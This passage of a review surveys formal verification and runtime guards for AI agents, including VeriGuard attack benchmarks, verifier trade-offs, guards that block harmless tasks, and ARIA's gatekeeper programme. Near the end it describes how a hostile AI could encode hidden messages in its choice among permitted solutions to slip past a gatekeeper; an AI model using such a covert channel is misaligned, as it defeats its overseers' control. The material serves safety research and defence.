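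In tests, AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all the hazardous actions of simulated household agents, and all the traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios. Checking a rule takes milliseconds. But AgentSpec proves nothing about the rules in advance, and each rule depends on the code that evaluates its condition. A rule against destructive commands, for example, works only if that code recognises those commands.

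*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a security request into a guard program, a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes a contract, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what must be true of its result. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every input the contract permits. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and tries again.

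For the payment agent, the contract could be that the function returns "allow" only if the payment is at most the approved amount. A proof would cover every pair of amounts. However, it would cover only the function, and not the language models that write the contract and supply the inputs. One model writes the contract, so a person has to check that it matches the original request. When the agent runs, another model reads the agent's output and fills in the function's inputs. If it fills in 10 when the agent has asked to pay 10,000, the function can allow the payment and still meet its contract. VeriGuard therefore relies on the model that reads the agent's output, even though it treats the agent's own model as untrusted.

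Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against four kinds of attack on agents. They compared it with a simpler guardrail, which asks a language model directly whether an action breaks the rules. Both reduced the success rate of the attacks to zero, but agents usually completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard:

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, guardrail | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
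|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

These results do not show what the proof contributed. When the team added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The proof would matter for inputs that the benchmark does not contain.

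### Assuming that the model does its job

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite assumption to the arbitrary chooser. It uses the proof checker Lean to verify workflows in which a language model carries out each step. Every step has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that it should establish. Lean4Agent checks that the conditions each step requires follow from those that earlier steps establish. For example, a step that edits a faulty file needs the file's name, so an earlier step must supply it.

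The proof assumes that the model can produce a step's specified result whenever the step's requirements are met, an assumption that Wang, Huang and colleagues call LLMExec. It does not guarantee that the model will succeed every time, or that it will do nothing else along the way. A workflow that passes is therefore consistent but may not be safe. After a run, the system checks whether each step produced its specified result, using Lean, ordinary programs or a language model as judge, to find any step that failed.

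These checks help developers build better workflows. In tests with five language models, workflows that passed verification did 14.8% better on average on 50 hard programming problems than workflows that failed it, and 9.07% better on 100 questions about AI papers.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check a single completed run. In the paper's example, an agent books a trip to Paris for $750 on a budget of $800, but the hotel stay begins on March 15 and the flight arrives on March 16. The solver confirms that the trip is within budget and that the dates break the user's rule. When a language model extracts the facts from the record, the verdict depends on whether the model read them correctly. The method can find a mistake that a human or AI judge overlooked, but it covers only that run.

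### Turning requirements into formal rules

Most people state requirements in ordinary language, so a person or a program has to translate them into a formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies by Pierre Dantas and colleagues, calls this step the bottleneck of the field. Its main evidence is the Planetarium result described earlier, in which GPT-4o got the meaning right in 24.8% of its translations into a planning language and the best fine-tuned model in 34.2%. If a translation is syntactically valid but has the wrong meaning, a verifier can prove a plan safe under a requirement nobody intended.

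More recent models have done better on a narrower task. Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 97 user requests in AgentDojo and had it list what each one required of the plan. For 85 requests, it identified exactly the right set of actions with lasting effects, such as sending a message. The model filled in one of ten fixed patterns, such as "b only after a", and ordinary code turned the result into a temporal logic formula. All 182 formulas were well-formed. When models wrote the formulas directly, Claude Haiku 4.5's were all valid for 96 of the 97 requests, but GPT-4.1 nano's were all valid for only 12.

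Safety rules written by a model can also be incomplete. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household agents. About 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards, so enforcing them perfectly would still let the other 29% through.

Automated analysis catches some of these mistakes. Cedar's analysis can detect a rule that permits everything or nothing. But if a manager asks for a refund limit of $500 and the rule allows $5,000, only someone who knows what the manager asked for can spot the error, because either limit makes sense as a rule.

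### Safety and task completion

Dantas and colleagues also highlight a study in which a verifier caught up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation. The study is Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, using two small open-weight models. The same model also served as the verifier, which rejected proposed actions and gave reasons. A task counted as safe only if an audit found no violation anywhere in it. The table compares agents with no verifier to agents whose verifier had the full safety rules:

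| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates of safe completion, but it mostly failed to improve them. Many violations involved customer details that the agent had made up. After a rejection, the agents rarely found an acceptable way to finish. The verifier also made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

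With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier caught 94% of unsafe proposals. Even a high catch rate can leave many tasks unsafe, because a single missed violation makes a task unsafe. If an agent makes ten unsafe proposals during a task and the verifier catches each with 94% probability, independently of the others, it catches all ten only 54% of the time. A program that enforces a precise rule would catch every violation of that rule. The agent would still have to find a permitted way to complete the task, which larger models may do better.

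The evidence on these questions is thin. Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims in the field with GRADE, a system from medicine for grading evidence. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. Both the Planetarium result and the 94% result are among the seven, because each rests on a single study in a narrow setting. The review by Dantas and colleagues also missed ten relevant earlier papers, which they found when they repeated the search in September 2026.

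How a system responds to a violation has a large effect on how much work gets done. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses, using VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
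| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the problem helped the agent finish its task, but blocking was still necessary to stop every attack. Agent-C, another system that Dantas and colleagues review, goes further by steering the model towards a permitted call as it writes. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the task-completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Safety rules therefore do not always reduce how much useful work an agent does, at least in restricted settings like these.

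Strict rules can still block harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT separately on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacks and almost no chance to repair a rejected plan:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it worked | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user asked | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeL blocked the plan | 9 |
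| Only CaMeLoT blocked the plan | 7 |

At least one of the systems blocked 33 of the 97 tasks, although nobody was attacking the agent. Many ordinary requests depend on untrusted text. To pay the bill in an email, for instance, an agent has to use an account number that somebody else wrote. CaMeLoT is especially cautious because it treats a value as untrusted whenever it cannot determine its source in advance.

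Developers can loosen the rules, but then a proof establishes less. If an agent may send messages to any address, no proof can rule out that it sends private data to a stranger. If it may send them only to addresses the user has typed in, a proof can rule that out, but the agent cannot reply to a new customer.

A permitted call can also do harm through its content. Rules can limit who receives an agent's emails and how many it sends, but an email to the right customer can still contain a false promise. An agent allowed to edit a file can introduce a security hole in it. The payment agent can describe a fraudulent invoice as genuine, and if the user approves it, the payment satisfies every rule. To prove that an agent cannot cause such harms, developers would need a precise test for a false promise or a misleading description.

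## Guaranteed Safe AI: a proposal to prove safety in a model of the world

A verifier would need a description of what each of an agent's permitted tool calls leads to, and of which outcomes count as harmful, to rule out harm from those calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes supplying both in mathematical form. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) traces the idea to a narrower proposal that Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made in September 2023.

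### The three parts and their levels

A "guaranteed safe" system comes with three things:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, and gives evidence that others can check.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases.

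The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. It also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers may know the probability that a generator will fail. For other quantities, they may know only a range of possible values. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the verifier must account for every value in the range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are independent, so level 4 in one column does not correspond to level 4 in another.

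| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | trained simulator that nobody can inspect | human judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | AI that generates causal models, tested against models from science | ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten, for limited properties that are easy to formalise | randomised tests built from templates |
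| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | automatic search for failures, using the system's responses |
| 5 | none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten, for comprehensive properties | sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
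| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | level 7, with a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think that only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 are strong enough for their purpose. The ACAS Xu proofs are at level 9, while most evaluations of language models are at levels 1 to 4.

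### A battery controller taken through all three parts

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) uses the power grid as its main example. Its specifications include never letting the voltage fall below a limit and always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. A simplified example of a hospital battery shows how the parts work together.

**Specification.** The hospital uses up to 4 megawatts and needs 30 minutes of backup power. The battery must therefore hold at least 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) at every reading.

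**World model.** Let s be the energy in the battery. Every 15 minutes, a controller chooses an amount u to take out and sell to the grid. If u is negative, the battery charges instead. The battery also loses an amount w, which engineers know only to be between 0 and 0.1 MWh. The next reading is

s' = s − u − w

The model also assumes that the grid can always supply the 0.1 MWh needed to replace the largest loss.

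**Verifier.** The verifier has to show that s' is at least 2 whenever s is. This is true if the controller never takes out more than s − 2.1, because then

s' ≥ s − (s − 2.1) − 0.1 = 2

A battery that starts with at least 2 MWh therefore never has a reading below 2, for any sequence of losses the model allows. The function 2 − s is a barrier certificate for this system.

The controller can be a neural network that also reads weather forecasts and electricity prices. Engineers could prove that its output obeys the limit for every input, as researchers did for the ACAS Xu networks, or have a small program check each output before it takes effect. In Dalrymple's plan, a powerful AI would design the controller and write the proof, and a separate program would have to verify the proof before anyone installed the controller.

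The proof does not cover a worn battery that loses 0.3 MWh between readings. Dalrymple therefore wants operators to keep comparing the real system with the model. If a reading is lower than the model allows, a simple backup controller can take over and charge the battery.

As with learned policies, small errors in the model add up over many steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The battery controller makes 35,040 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is 96.6%, but if ε is one in 10,000, it is only 3%. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear plants often have to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. Matching that would require an ε of about three in a billion.

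### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, had three parts: mathematical languages and software for models and proofs, an £18 million award to develop the necessary machine learning, and applications. ARIA hoped that successful applications would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", programs that check its outputs against a specification.

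In April 2025, nine teams received funding for applications, as the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports. The programme then changed direction twice:

- In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team.
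- In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and moved the money towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had wanted to show that a gatekeeper is a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. Rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In her May 2026 programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by building tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs.

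The programme has produced little evidence so far about guarantees for physical systems. One of the Oxford projects coordinates electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that grid operators don't adopt learned controllers of this kind because the controllers lack safety guarantees. The project's main outputs in 2026 were a method for training such controllers and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency, and they did not include a proof that either is safe. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. As of December 2026, ARIA's account of the programme includes no physical system that runs under a numerical safety guarantee.

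The new cybersecurity work consists of eight projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), teams will build verified software in eight-week rounds, and an independent group will try to break it in each round. An earlier US military research programme, HACMS (2012–2017), produced verified flight software, including some for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break into.

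### Whether anyone can model people and biology

Besides batteries, the 2024 paper suggests using an AI to bound the risk that a DNA sequence could help produce a pathogen or a toxin. It also suggests having an AI design ways of engineering the climate and prove that they stabilise it without damaging ecosystems. No one has built the models that such proofs would need.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes this objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He estimates that proving a DNA sequence is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

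A related critique is that predicting a virus's effects requires simulating a whole human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified bacterial cell. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a guarantee does not need an exact prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This over-approximation would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that her wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities. The test would also need a reliable bound on how any two proteins interact, and it would not cover toxins.

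Omohundro gives a different answer in the comments on Ammann's essay. He wants a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, and engineers to prove that a DNA synthesis machine can make only those. The proof would then be about software and hardware, which engineers know how to model. The board would still make the biological judgement, so this goal is narrower than the 2024 paper's.

People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of possible behaviour and requiring the specification to hold for all of it, but choosing the range is difficult. A self-driving car that travels at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. If the model includes pedestrians stepping out 5 metres ahead, no controller can be proved never to hit anyone. If the model excludes this, a proof may be possible, but some real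 pedestrians will still step out that close.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

The battery's specification is easy to write but incomplete. A controller could keep the hospital's battery full by drawing so much electricity that a neighbouring street loses power. Engineers can add a rule against this once they think of it. A rule against "harm" would cover all such cases, but engineers would have to define harm mathematically.

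Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this difficulty. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful, for example, can depend on many facts about the reader and the world. A specification could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a neural network's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict.

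Ammann's main reply is to limit the scope. A specification can list states to avoid in one setting without defining harm in general. She recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks many narrow applications could still add up to broad coverage.

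Hatfield-Dodds objects in the comments that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but justify its importance by saying that society needs rigorous guarantees for advanced AI in general. The objection has merit, because limiting the scope makes the proposal more plausible but excludes chatbots and most general-purpose agents. The narrower scope is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper's examples, which include household robots and medical advice.

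### When the world departs from the model

Even a good world model can be wrong about the particular system it is applied to. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. Martinez Suñe, who now works at ARIA, adds that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm, so the proposal does not promise a failure rate of zero.

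The other reply is monitoring, which Ammann illustrates with a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers could not easily model how the ball meets the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated the contact with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had proved a bound on the error. A monitor could compare the ball's real path with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if they differed too much.

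The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring can check whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring helps only if measurements reveal an error in the model early enough and a safe fallback exists. A battery that loses charge faster than the model predicts meets both requirements, but a released pathogen does not, because by the time anyone notices the error there may be nothing safe to switch to.

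A fallback can also make the proof easier. In one design that Ammann describes, the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which a simpler, trusted controller can recover, so it doesn't have to be proved safe forever. The verifier checks about two steps ahead, and the simpler controller takes over if the main one is about to leave those states. As with a shield, the engineers still need a correct model to know which states are recoverable.

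### AI systems that write proofs

Formal verification has been rare mainly because it takes so much work. Ammann's 2026 article gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

AI is making such proofs easier to produce. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a method he calls "vericoding". A person writes the specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small proof checker rejects any faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Dalrymple points out that requiring a proof also makes cheating harder, because memorised answers can be enough to pass tests but not to produce a valid proof.

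AI models have quickly become better at writing verified programs. Ammann reports that on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 specifications in the language Lean. The models could search Lean's mathematical library and revise their work when the checker rejected it. With up to 50 model calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%. Yao concludes that the field now needs harder benchmarks taken from modern code.

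In 2026, a team working on Lean also had a general-purpose AI rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. The theorem covers every possible file, but it does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

The specification therefore matters more as AI takes over the search for proofs. According to Ammann's programme plan, trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can also help with these by drafting models and looking for surprising consequences. But while a proof checker can mechanically reject a wrong proof, no program can do the same for a wrong world model, such as one that understates the battery's losses.

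Anyone relying on a proof also needs to know that it applies to the system in use. For example, a buyer can check a proof about a battery controller in seconds, but still has to find out whether the installed controller is the one in the proof. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

### Verified software and trained networks

Most of the recent progress concerns ordinary software, which is easier to verify than a trained network. Programmers usually know what each part of a program should do, so they can specify it. They or an AI can also rewrite the program to simplify the proof, as the Lean team did with zlib, whereas rearranging a trained network's weights into a clearer form risks changing what the network does.

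The two kinds of proof also establish different things. If engineers prove that the software running a language model performs every multiplication correctly, they have shown that it computes exactly the reply the weights determine, even if that reply is a recipe for a poison.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can handle. Omohundro agrees that verifying large transformers directly is unlikely to be practical, which is why he and Tegmark propose gatekeepers. The language model can run any computation, but it has to submit each solution with a proof, and the gatekeeper lets only proved solutions take effect.

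A gatekeeper's specification may allow many solutions, and a hostile AI could use its choice among them to send a hidden message. If a controller has 1,024 acceptable designs, the choice can carry 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

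For networks that have to control something directly, such as part of a power grid, Ammann's plan relies on certificates that are neural networks, like the neural barrier certificates described earlier. An AI would find each certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. But the controllers in the 2026 competition were all small, and a power grid may need much larger ones.

Another option is to replace the network with an explicit program. Tegmark conjectures that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will be able to turn more of what they know into verified programs. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit programs to remain worse than neural networks at the tasks networks do best. If so, people would still have to rely on networks that nobody has proved safe for those tasks.
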